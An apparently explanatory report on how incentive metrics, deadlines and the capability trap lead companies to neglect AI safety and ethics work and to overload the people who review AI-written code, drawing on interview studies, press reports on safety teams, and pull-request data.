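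Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces to Marilyn Strathern. In the two-task model, the count of features stays accurate and the harm is to work that isn't counted. Under Goodhart's law, the count stops tracking even the work it was meant to measure, as when Amazon staff ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb a ranking. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Both problems can occur together, since an engineer who splits one change into five to raise her count also loses time she could have spent on testing.

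### How pressure wears a team down

Deadlines alone can cause a company to lose safety work, even if it pays no bonus for features, according to Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). They studied why so many companies start programmes to improve their factories or product development and then abandon them. They call their explanation the capability trap.

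It starts with a simple relationship: what a team produces depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done in each hour. Capability comes from working tests, maintained machines, good documentation and trained people, and it declines if nobody looks after it. The trap then closes in steps:

1. The team falls short of its target, and managers put pressure on everybody to produce more.
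2. People work longer and take fewer breaks until they have no more time to give.
3. To find more hours, they take shortcuts, such as skipping maintenance, training or documentation.
4. Output rises at once, because capability takes time to decline. Repenning and Sterman call this a "grace period".
5. Capability wears away, and output falls below the target again.
6. Managers apply more pressure, and the team cuts the little upkeep that remains.

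Cutting upkeep can raise output for months before lowering it. Suppose engineers on a team each spend 32 hours a week building and eight on upkeep, which includes repairing tests and looking into odd results. Under pressure, they cut upkeep to two hours and build for 38. If capability then falls by 3% a month, their output averages 7% above the old level over the first six months and 11% below it over the next six. A manager who reviews them twice a year would give them a good rating at the first review, even though cutting upkeep will lower their output by the second.

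Recovery is hard for the same reason. A team that restores its eight hours of upkeep has less time to build right away, so its output falls further before it improves. Managers who expect quick results may conclude that the new approach has failed and drop it.

Repenning and Sterman think that managers often fail to recognise the trap because the evidence seems to show that their staff are at fault. In one of their examples, managers believe that employees are slacking and push them harder. Output rises by the equivalent of six hours' work per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and the other four from cuts to training and improvement that the managers don't see. The managers attribute all six hours to being tougher, three times its real effect, and feel sure that people had been lazy. When output falls months later, they assume that people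 are slacking again.

Employees make this mistake easier to make by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid the faults in their own part of the product and hoped that somebody else's would be discovered first. Companies in the trap also come to depend on people who rescue projects at the last minute, and promote them. Once these people are senior managers, they tend to favour others like themselves, and an engineer who prevents emergencies has fewer chances to impress them.

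This account fits some kinds of safety work better than others. If a team stops maintaining the tests that catch faults early, it will spend more time on emergency repairs, and somebody will eventually notice the lost output. But if it stops checking whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English, its output may not fall at all. The harm falls on those users, and the team may face no consequences until a journalist or a regulator finds the problem.

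### The companies behind the capability trap

The theory grew out of a study of a US carmaker's division that designed and made electronic parts. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) use 64 interviews, company records and observation to compare two improvement programmes there under the same executive. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other was meant to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their job.

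Under the development programme, engineers were supposed to record designs in a shared library so that others could reuse them. They skipped this to meet deadlines, and one recalled that missing a launch was "the only thing they shoot you for". Their managers said they lacked discipline. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference between the factories' results and the development programme's mainly to timing. The factories saw gains within months, which freed time for more improvement, while a development project took over three years. By then, too much else had changed for anyone to tell whether the programme had worked.

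They acknowledge that two programmes in one company are a narrow basis for a general theory, and that knowing whether a programme succeeded or failed affects how people remember it. They also give figures from cases in the chemical and oil industries. In 1991, Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, but its equipment ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent any.

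A team at Du Pont built a simulation game that let staff experience the trap in a few hours. By the end of 1993, plants that had adopted the programme had cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so those that adopted the programme may have had better managers or keener staff.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team saved $1.5 million a year by stopping the refinery from burning off butane. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000, and some team members had known how to do it for eight years. But BP announced in 1996 that it would close the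 refinery, which gave the remaining workers an unusually strong motive to improve it. Both cases are successes chosen by people who believed in the method, so they show that a company can escape the trap but not how often companies fall into it.

### What to expect at an AI company racing to release

Suppose Ruth's company learns that a rival will launch a similar chatbot in May, and starts paying larger bonuses for features. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, engineers who work on both features and safety will put less effort into safety, especially into checks that nobody else sees. Dedicated safety testers who are paid separately should change less. The company could test this by having an outside team examine a sample of work from before and after the change without telling the engineers, much as the inspectors did in Fujian. If the quality of the unseen safety work stayed the same or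 improved, that would count against the prediction, at least for that company. An equal decline among the dedicated testers would also count against it, because it would suggest a cause other than the bonus.

Repenning and Sterman expect trouble even if the company pays no bonus. The May deadline should first bring faster releases and less upkeep, then more faults, more emergency repairs and slower releases. They expect the trap to be most likely where staff are fully occupied, improvements take a long time to show results, and much else changes in the meantime. A company that replaces its models every few months while its engineers work weekends meets at least two of these conditions. The theory would be weaker if a company cut upkeep for several years without more faults or slower work, which would suggest that much of the upkeep had been useless. It would also be weaker if managers usually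 responded to new faults by restoring the hours cut from upkeep rather than pushing people harder.

The two accounts differ most clearly in how quickly testing should recover once the pressure ends. If the bonus was the only problem, Ruth should return to testing as soon as the company withdraws it, and the test should be as good as before within weeks. If the team has fallen into the capability trap, the pharmacists' answers will be out of date, half the automated checks will be broken, and the person who understood them may have left. The company would have to accept slower releases for months before the testing recovered.

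## What AI ethics and safety staff report

Most of the evidence about AI companies comes from interviews in which researchers ask ethics workers about their work and how their employers treat it. Many companies call this work "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Nobody has published an inspection of an AI company similar to the one in the Fujian factories, where secret inspectors could count defects.

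### Work outside the job description

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All of them did responsible-AI work that affected products. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance evaluations. Several companies created full-time teams only after volunteers found possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

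Most interviewees said no metric captured the effect of their work. Those in product teams often had to describe that effect using figures the company already tracked, such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). A fairness check that stops a hiring tool from rejecting qualified women may not change any of these figures. A few people worked at organisations that had begun to evaluate AI risks in their products, and a small number said responsible AI was an explicit part of their paid job.

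*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners at 17 companies, most of which left fairness work out of their annual evaluations. Much of the work was explaining things to colleagues. One engineer maintained a guide to AI fairness that sometimes needed several major revisions in a week. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one.

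Some practitioners added fairness questions to their company's privacy assessment, which teams already took seriously. This got the questions answered and brought in new allies. But a company that counts privacy assessments will probably credit the privacy team with the result.

Researchers often find interviewees through their own contacts, so several studies could be drawing on the same circle of dissatisfied people. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, used a recruitment agency instead. They interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022, and they too found that the way companies organised the work burdened the people trying to do it.

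### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues give the fullest account of how ethics work loses out to product work. They interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the ethics workers found product teams friendly, but the teams had launch dates to meet, and the ethics workers had no authority to change those dates.

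Product managers decided how to spend time and money. If a dataset was biased, an ethics worker without a budget had to persuade the product team to pay for new labels. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, remembered teams telling her they had no time because they had to launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said sometimes no vice-president would support an ethics team that was getting in the way of a launch.

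Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Several interviewees said that teams were much more receptive to advice at the design stage. Ethics workers may get less credit for early advice, though, because it can change a product without delaying it, so neither the dashboard nor the launch calendar records its effect.

Siva, a director who did not work on ethics, said that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He had a point about capacity, since a fairness team of ten cannot examine hundreds of products closely. He also said that good management was why ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

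Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that quarterly company goals such as revenue or monthly users would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early in his career, someone told him that everything would change if he could persuade the chief executive to adopt one North Star metric for ethics or fairness.

James, a doctoral student, had the same difficulty while interning at a company that depended on user engagement. His team studied whether to make the company's AI products more responsible by adding "friction", meaning features that slow users down. To persuade the company, the team had to show that the company would lose more money without friction than with it. James saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

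An invented example shows why. Suppose slowing users down costs $2 million a year in advertising, and leaving the product alone carries some risk of a scandal that would cost $100 million. The company should slow users down if

probability of a scandal × $100 million > $2 million

so the risk has to be above 2% a year. The company can measure the lost advertising within weeks by trying the slower version on some of its users. It has no such way to learn whether the risk of a scandal is 1% or 5%. If managers insist on proof, they will leave the product alone in both cases, although at 5% this costs the company an average of $3 million a year more than slowing users down. The sum also leaves out any harm to users that does not cost the company money.

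Ethics workers also recommended fairness toolkits, programs that show how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers responded by asking what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. They needed a target to know when the job was finished, but the right target depends on what the company means by fair.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 40 of the women and 50 of the men would repay. A model approves 90% of those who would repay and nobody else, so it approves 36 women and 45 men. The model scores 80% (36 ÷ 45) if fairness means similar approval rates for all women and men who apply, but 100% if it means similar approval rates for the women and men who would repay. An engineer cannot choose between these definitions by looking at the data, because the choice depends on things like why fewer of the women would repay and whether the lender should try to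 make up for it.

Reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. James had three managers in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Dave prepared for meetings by finding out who had the most influence in a product team, and that knowledge goes out of date when the team changes. An adviser probably loses more credit in a reorganisation than a programmer does, because a new manager can find Daniel's forty merged changes under his name in version control but will not have heard an ethics worker's conversations.

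Individuals therefore took personal risks to raise concerns. Sam said that arguing loudly for slowing down was risky because the company's process didn't provide for it. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics programme, partly because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups. She had to stay diplomatic even when colleagues' remarks reminded her of racist internet forums.

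Ali and colleagues conclude that promotions depend on launches and North Star metrics rather than on ethics goals. They base this on what interviewees said about company goals, not on ratings or promotion records. The conclusion is still plausible, and it agrees with what practitioners in the 2023 fairness workshops said about their annual evaluations.

### Fourteen ways to persuade a colleague

Ethics workers do get some of what they want. *RAI Advocacy*, a paper by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu from the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics, examines how. The researchers interviewed 22 people in the United States and Canada who described themselves as advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Eight had the work in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and eight raised problems as they came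 up in their ordinary work. The researchers identified five obstacles and fourteen strategies for dealing with them.

| Obstacle | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues do not know about responsible AI | Speak up in meetings; describe past failures; adapt the message to each audience |
| Colleagues do not see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to company policy; build on values they already hold, such as privacy |
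| Colleagues see the advocate as an opponent | Act as a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through what could go wrong |
| Nobody is sure what the risks are | Ask people with different expertise; write short, specific documents |
| Nobody is sure what to do about them | Accept small improvements; rely on a network of other advocates |

Some of these strategies make the work more effective but harder to credit. One advocate avoided the term "responsible AI" with her product team and talked about good design for users instead. If the team then fixes a harmful feature, it will probably record the fix as a design improvement. Another advocate told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails already protected against harm. Giving the team the credit may have won it over.

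Other strategies leave a record that managers can use. One advocate showed executives a table of about 50 practices, each rated "crawl", "walk" or "run", with every row at "crawl". When the executives asked how to get to "walk", the advocate could give them a timeline and a headcount. The same advocate preferred reporting a fall in the number of problems over several years to asking people to imagine how bad things would otherwise have been. That works for harms that happen often enough to count. Another advocate's manager asked how much carbon a proposed research project would remove, a question the advocate called "an impossible ask".

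Several interviewees described the work as exhausting, especially on top of their normal jobs. One said that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but left it out of the company's formal objectives, and that people "weren't really being recognized for it". Another had started working mainly with colleagues who already cared, because persuading the rest took too much energy. This is sensible for someone with little time, but it means the most indifferent teams get the least scrutiny.

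The study shows what advocates try and what they think works. To find out which strategies change products, researchers would have to compare teams that advocates approached in different ways. Duran and colleagues note that they collected their data when the political climate in the United States favoured responsible AI, so advocates may find some of the arguments less useful now.

### What has changed since 2023

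*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, people usually tested for bias because they cared about it personally or because a scandal had forced the company to act. From 2023 onwards, more studies describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and review committees. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes the same shift from self-motivated advocates to staff formally assigned the work, but also reports continuing pushback from leaders.

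In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that AI ethics was being treated as a more important issue than before. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different samples, but the practitioners may have been describing how people talked about ethics rather than how much companies spent on it.

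The credit practitioners get has changed most clearly for documentation. Earlier studies found that people usually recorded how a model performs on their own initiative, and that companies rarely rewarded them for it. In some recent studies, writing good records had become one of the key performance indicators employers use to assess practitioners. This gives managers a reason to count the work, but some practitioners worry that documentation will become mere form-filling.

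Priorities seem to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Recent studies still describe small teams, insecure jobs and too little time for thorough evaluation, and start-ups have particular difficulty finding time and staff. In some studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided the field because other work had more resources. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis based on nine interviews, Malone-Gawu (2025) found that practitioners still had to justify fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance metrics.

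The count of 120 papers shows that the complaint extends beyond a few unhappy teams. The papers are not 120 independent findings, however, because researchers have studied many of the same large companies. The count also combines papers from every year, so it cannot show whether the problem is becoming less common.

The review also suggests that the work may have low standing because some of it is done poorly, in which case a manager's low rating may be correct. More than 120 papers found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the training to do it well. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

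### Who gets interviewed, and about what

The people who agree to an interview may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those with the worst stories may have stayed silent. But an engineer whose company rewards her safety work also has less reason to call herself an advocate or spend an hour discussing obstacles. We cannot tell which effect is larger.

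The questions also encouraged people to talk about difficulties. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, and Duran and colleagues asked for examples of pushback and how people coped when they felt drained. Both approaches were reasonable ways to study obstacles, but they would produce complaints in almost any workplace.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Engineers who maintain build systems, answer support requests or repair old code may also feel that their employers undervalue their work. If researchers asked them the same questions and got the same answers, the problem would be that employers undervalue invisible work in general, and rewarding only ethics workers would not solve most of it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 reviewed studies, and only two used controlled experiments.

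Interviewees can report more reliably on whether a self-assessment form they just filled out had a place for fairness work than on why an executive rejected their proposal. One interviewee told Duran and colleagues that top executives did not care about responsible AI at all, and the researchers acknowledged that this might be perception rather than reality.

### Safety teams at frontier AI companies

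Much of the public evidence about safety researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, comes from resignations and press reports. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise and that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

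Researchers who lose computing power can also get less credit later, because they run fewer experiments and have fewer results to publish or to describe in their next review. A manager who sees only the results may conclude that the team was unproductive.

In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

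OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web. Early in 2026, the company disbanded its mission alignment team after 16 months and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned later that year. News that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving followed days later, according to Gizmodo.

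This history resembles the reorganisations that Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained about, but closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told WIRED that safety work should be part of developing new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Ethics workers had asked for much the same thing. OpenAI could support his claim by showing that safety findings changed more designs and launches after the merger than before it. Safety researchers might still get less individual credit, because those who join a model-building team may have to compete for ratings with the people who build the model.

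The shortage of resources may also not have been specific to safety. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a former senior employee said the company made it very hard to direct resources to "other kinds of research". If every project outside the main product had trouble getting chips, the race to improve ChatGPT is part of the explanation. Unlike those projects, the Superalignment team had a public promise of computing power.

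There is also evidence that safety staff can gain status and advance in their careers. Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and was running safety systems three years later. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Mia Glaese, who took over Heidecke's teams, is a vice-president. All three held senior jobs at one company, so their careers don't show what happens to most safety staff.

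Published documents can also make safety and ethics work easier to see. In a 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that more companies were using system cards, which are reports that describe an AI system and its risks. An engineer whose test appears in a system card can cite the card in her self-assessment.

Some staff also describe leaders who take the dangers seriously. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee at a frontier company said that its leaders raised worries about AI unprompted and encouraged employees to think about them. A doctoral student in the same study doubted that most AI researchers considered the problem. Safety may therefore have higher standing at some of these companies than in universities, although leaders can discuss a danger openly without giving anyone time, money or a promotion for reducing it.

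Companies' formal safety commitments vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies. On risk culture, which includes building attention to risk into everyday work, eight companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA scored 75%, partly for including risk-aware practices in the daily work of its engineers and product managers. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%. These scores measure written policies, so they may not reflect how carefully a company works in practice.

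### Credit, authority and disagreement

An engineer who says that her company does not value safety could mean several things, including that she gets no credit for safety work or that she has no authority over launch decisions. Suppose Ruth's test finds a fault in her company's chatbot. The company might postpone the launch because of the test, then give her a poor rating for merging only three changes. Or her manager might praise the test and give her the top rating, while the company launches the chatbot on time with the fault.

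The company's leaders might instead read Ruth's report, accept her figures and decide that the chatbot will help more children than it harms. Ruth may think they are badly wrong, but if they considered the evidence properly and rated her fairly, she has lost an argument about priorities. Neither a better performance review nor a better metric would change their decision, because they already agree with her about the facts.

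The volunteers Rakova and colleagues describe lacked credit because they could not fit their work into their evaluations. Dave mainly lacked authority, since he expected to tell teams to cancel launches without being senior enough to make them. Leike described a disagreement about priorities. The refused requests for chips suggest he also lacked control over resources, but nothing in his public statement suggests OpenAI gave him poor ratings.

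These problems can also cause one another. A company that gives safety staff low ratings will promote fewer of them, so fewer will be senior enough to stop a launch. Leaders who consider a risk unimportant will probably give little credit for reducing it. An interviewee who has experienced all of these problems may reasonably describe them as one, and a researcher who hears only that account will have trouble separating them.

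Company records could help show whether the main problem is credit, authority or disagreement. For each serious safety recommendation, a researcher could note whether the company followed it, what reason the decision-maker gave, and how the person who made the recommendation was rated at their next review. If companies followed most recommendations but gave the people who made them poor ratings, the main problem would be a lack of credit. If ratings were good but teams ignored the recommendations without giving reasons, it would be a lack of authority. Detailed reasons for rejecting recommendations would suggest disagreement, although a decision-maker can also invent good reasons afterwards.

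No published study appears to compare promotion rates for safety or ethics staff with those for similar product engineers. Such a study would have to compare people at the same level with similar earlier ratings, because companies may assign stronger or weaker engineers to safety work. If 20% of product engineers and 15% of safety staff are promoted in a typical year, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with 100 safety staff would have to use nine years of records or combine its data with competitors' data.

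## Reviewing code written by AI

Researchers have detailed records of code review, one kind of oversight work, though they lack promotion records for safety staff. Version control stores every proposed change to a codebase, along with reviewers' comments and approvals. These records show that AI coding tools have given reviewers much more work, most of which the usual productivity metrics don't measure.

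### What a reviewer does

Suppose Daniel asks an AI agent for a change that lets the medicines chatbot remember a user's earlier questions. He opens a pull request, and Ruth reviews it. She reads his description to learn what the change is for, then reads the 400 changed lines, works out how they affect the rest of the code, and checks whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. She asks what happens if a mother asks about her own headache and then about her son's. Daniel tries it and finds that the chatbot uses the mother's age to work out the boy's dose. His agent fixes the fault, Ruth reads and approves the new version, and Daniel merges the change.

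The dashboard adds one merged pull request to Daniel's total. If the company also counts reviews, as GitLab does, Ruth gets credit for one review. She would have got the same credit for approving the change after a minute, without reading it.

Companies count authors' work because each merged change is finished and credited to a named person. The value of a review depends on how carefully the reviewer read the code, but the software records only the reviewer's comments and approval.

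AI widens this gap by making code faster to write. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, so reviewing takes up 20% of a team's time. If an agent cuts the writing time to half an hour and the review still takes an hour, the team can merge more than three times as many changes, but reviewing, which the merge count leaves out, now takes up two thirds of its time.

### A company that doubled its output

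In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

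The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table applies the percentages from He and colleagues to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
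| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the share of changes they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A count of completed reviews would have made reviewers look much more productive. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which.

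The company's chosen metric, merged pull requests per engineer, showed none of this. The available signs of quality did not get worse either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and declines in maintainability.

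This was one company, and it did not limit its spending on AI tools. A broader survey suggests that many others have the same bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest constraint on delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

### What reviewers report

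Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how it feels to review code written by AI, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, they also surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code. They emailed 28,130 people and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% if only completed surveys count. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews.

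Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared reviewing then and now:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Feeling mentally drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Authors who cannot explain their own change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
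| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Descriptions that leave out needed context | 20% | 47% |

About 240 to 320 people answered each of these questions, except the one about keeping up. In a larger group, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 41% said they felt pressure to go faster at least that often.

The interviews help explain the pressure. One developer said leaders assume that AI can finish a task in 40 minutes, but the time for code review is "not factored into anything". Another said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A third mentioned a requirement to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews than careful reviewing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, people in this situation neglect the unrewarded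 task.

AI also removed some of the clues that reviewers had used to save time. They used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's. One interviewee now examines every change as if an intern had written it, because he cannot tell how much of it the colleague has read.

Descriptions of changes did improve, probably because AI writes them. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and many worked on older code that AI handles less well, so their experience may not be typical. The survey is also limited, because respondents had to remember what reviewing used to be like, and the 91% of people who did not respond may differ from those who did. For example, overloaded reviewers had more reason to complain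 but less time to fill in a survey.

Using AI to review code did not seem to solve the problem. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for reviewing or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are quicker to try such tools. A tool could therefore help them a great deal and still leave them more stretched than colleagues who never needed it. Even so, 78% of users said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster.

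The survey also asked which remedies people had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Better records of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
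| More people or hours for reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages about good reviewing | 22% | 3% |

Encouraging or rewarding reviewing ranked fourth of 14 remedies, although relatively few people had seen it done. If people chose only from remedies they had seen, about 59% of those who had seen managers encourage or reward reviewing put it in their top two, compared with 35% of those who had seen extra people or hours provided. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether teams that rewarded reviewers caught more faults.

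The two most popular remedies move work from the reviewer back to the author. If Daniel had tested his change with a parent and a child before opening the pull request, Ruth would have had one fewer fault to find. He would also have merged slightly fewer changes that week, so a company that rewards him for the number he merges gives him a reason to leave the checking to her.

### Who takes on the extra reviewing

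Extra reviewing tends to fall on experienced developers because they know the code well enough to judge other people's changes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect after the first release of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. The June 2021 preview officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, so developers who worked in others, such as Java and C++, could serve as a comparison group.

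This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of Copilot = change in supported languages − change in other languages

If commits rose by 10% in the supported languages and by 4% in the others, the method would attribute about six percentage points of the increase to Copilot. It removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as holidays or the pandemic. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Copilot.

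The data cover Microsoft-owned open-source projects from a year before the release to a year after. Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code than expected from the comparison. For a given number of pull requests, they also needed 2.4% more follow-up changes before the code was acceptable.

Different people produced the extra code and did the extra reviewing. Xu and colleagues divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits they had made before the release. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, the core developers, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits.

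Comparing these groups by commit count would be misleading. Before the release, the average core developer at Microsoft made 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. With changes of the size the study found, those figures would become about 790 and 177. An occasional contributor who used to make 20 commits a year would now make 29. The core developer would still have far more commits, but a manager who looks at trends would see the occasional contributor improving quickly and the core developer declining. Counting each review as equal to a commit would barely help, because the core developer's total would still fall by 15%.

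It is less certain that reviewing caused the decline. Eleven extra reviews a year could hardly take as long as 186 commits, unless each review became much slower. The increase in reviewing by core developers was only borderline significant in the study's main model. People chosen for an unusually busy year also tend to be less busy the next, with or without Copilot. Comparing core developers only with core developers in other languages would deal with this. Xu and colleagues say they analysed each group separately, but it is unclear from their equation whether they split the comparison group in the same way.

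They also could not see who used Copilot. The 2021 version completed lines of code, while today's agents write whole changes. The study is therefore better evidence that AI can shift work towards experienced developers than of how much work it shifts now. Review load doubled at He and colleagues' company, which is a more recent and much larger change.

### Outages and senior sign-off

Some companies respond to faults by requiring more review, which adds to the same people's load. The best-known case of 2026 is Amazon's, though the company disputes much of it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site within a week in March, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders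 in the outage of 2 March and about 6.3 million in the outage of 5 March.

The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, but that reference was deleted before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

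Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. That report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, since the two-review rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not it was made with AI.

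The dispute is poor evidence on whether AI-written code causes more outages. If Amazon's account is right, the AI tool did harm through its advice, so a rule about reviewing AI-written code might not have helped. Outsiders would need outage rates from before and after the reset to judge whether the extra reviews worked.

The time a sign-off rule takes from the person who signs is easier to estimate. Suppose one senior engineer has to approve every change by eight colleagues, who each open 44 pull requests a month, as at He and colleagues' company. At 15 minutes each, the 352 approvals take 88 hours, more than half of a working month. She will merge fewer changes of her own, and there will be no record of the outages she prevents. If she spends only three minutes on each approval to keep her own count up, she will check very little, even though the rule looks strict.

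### Can AI take over the reviewing?

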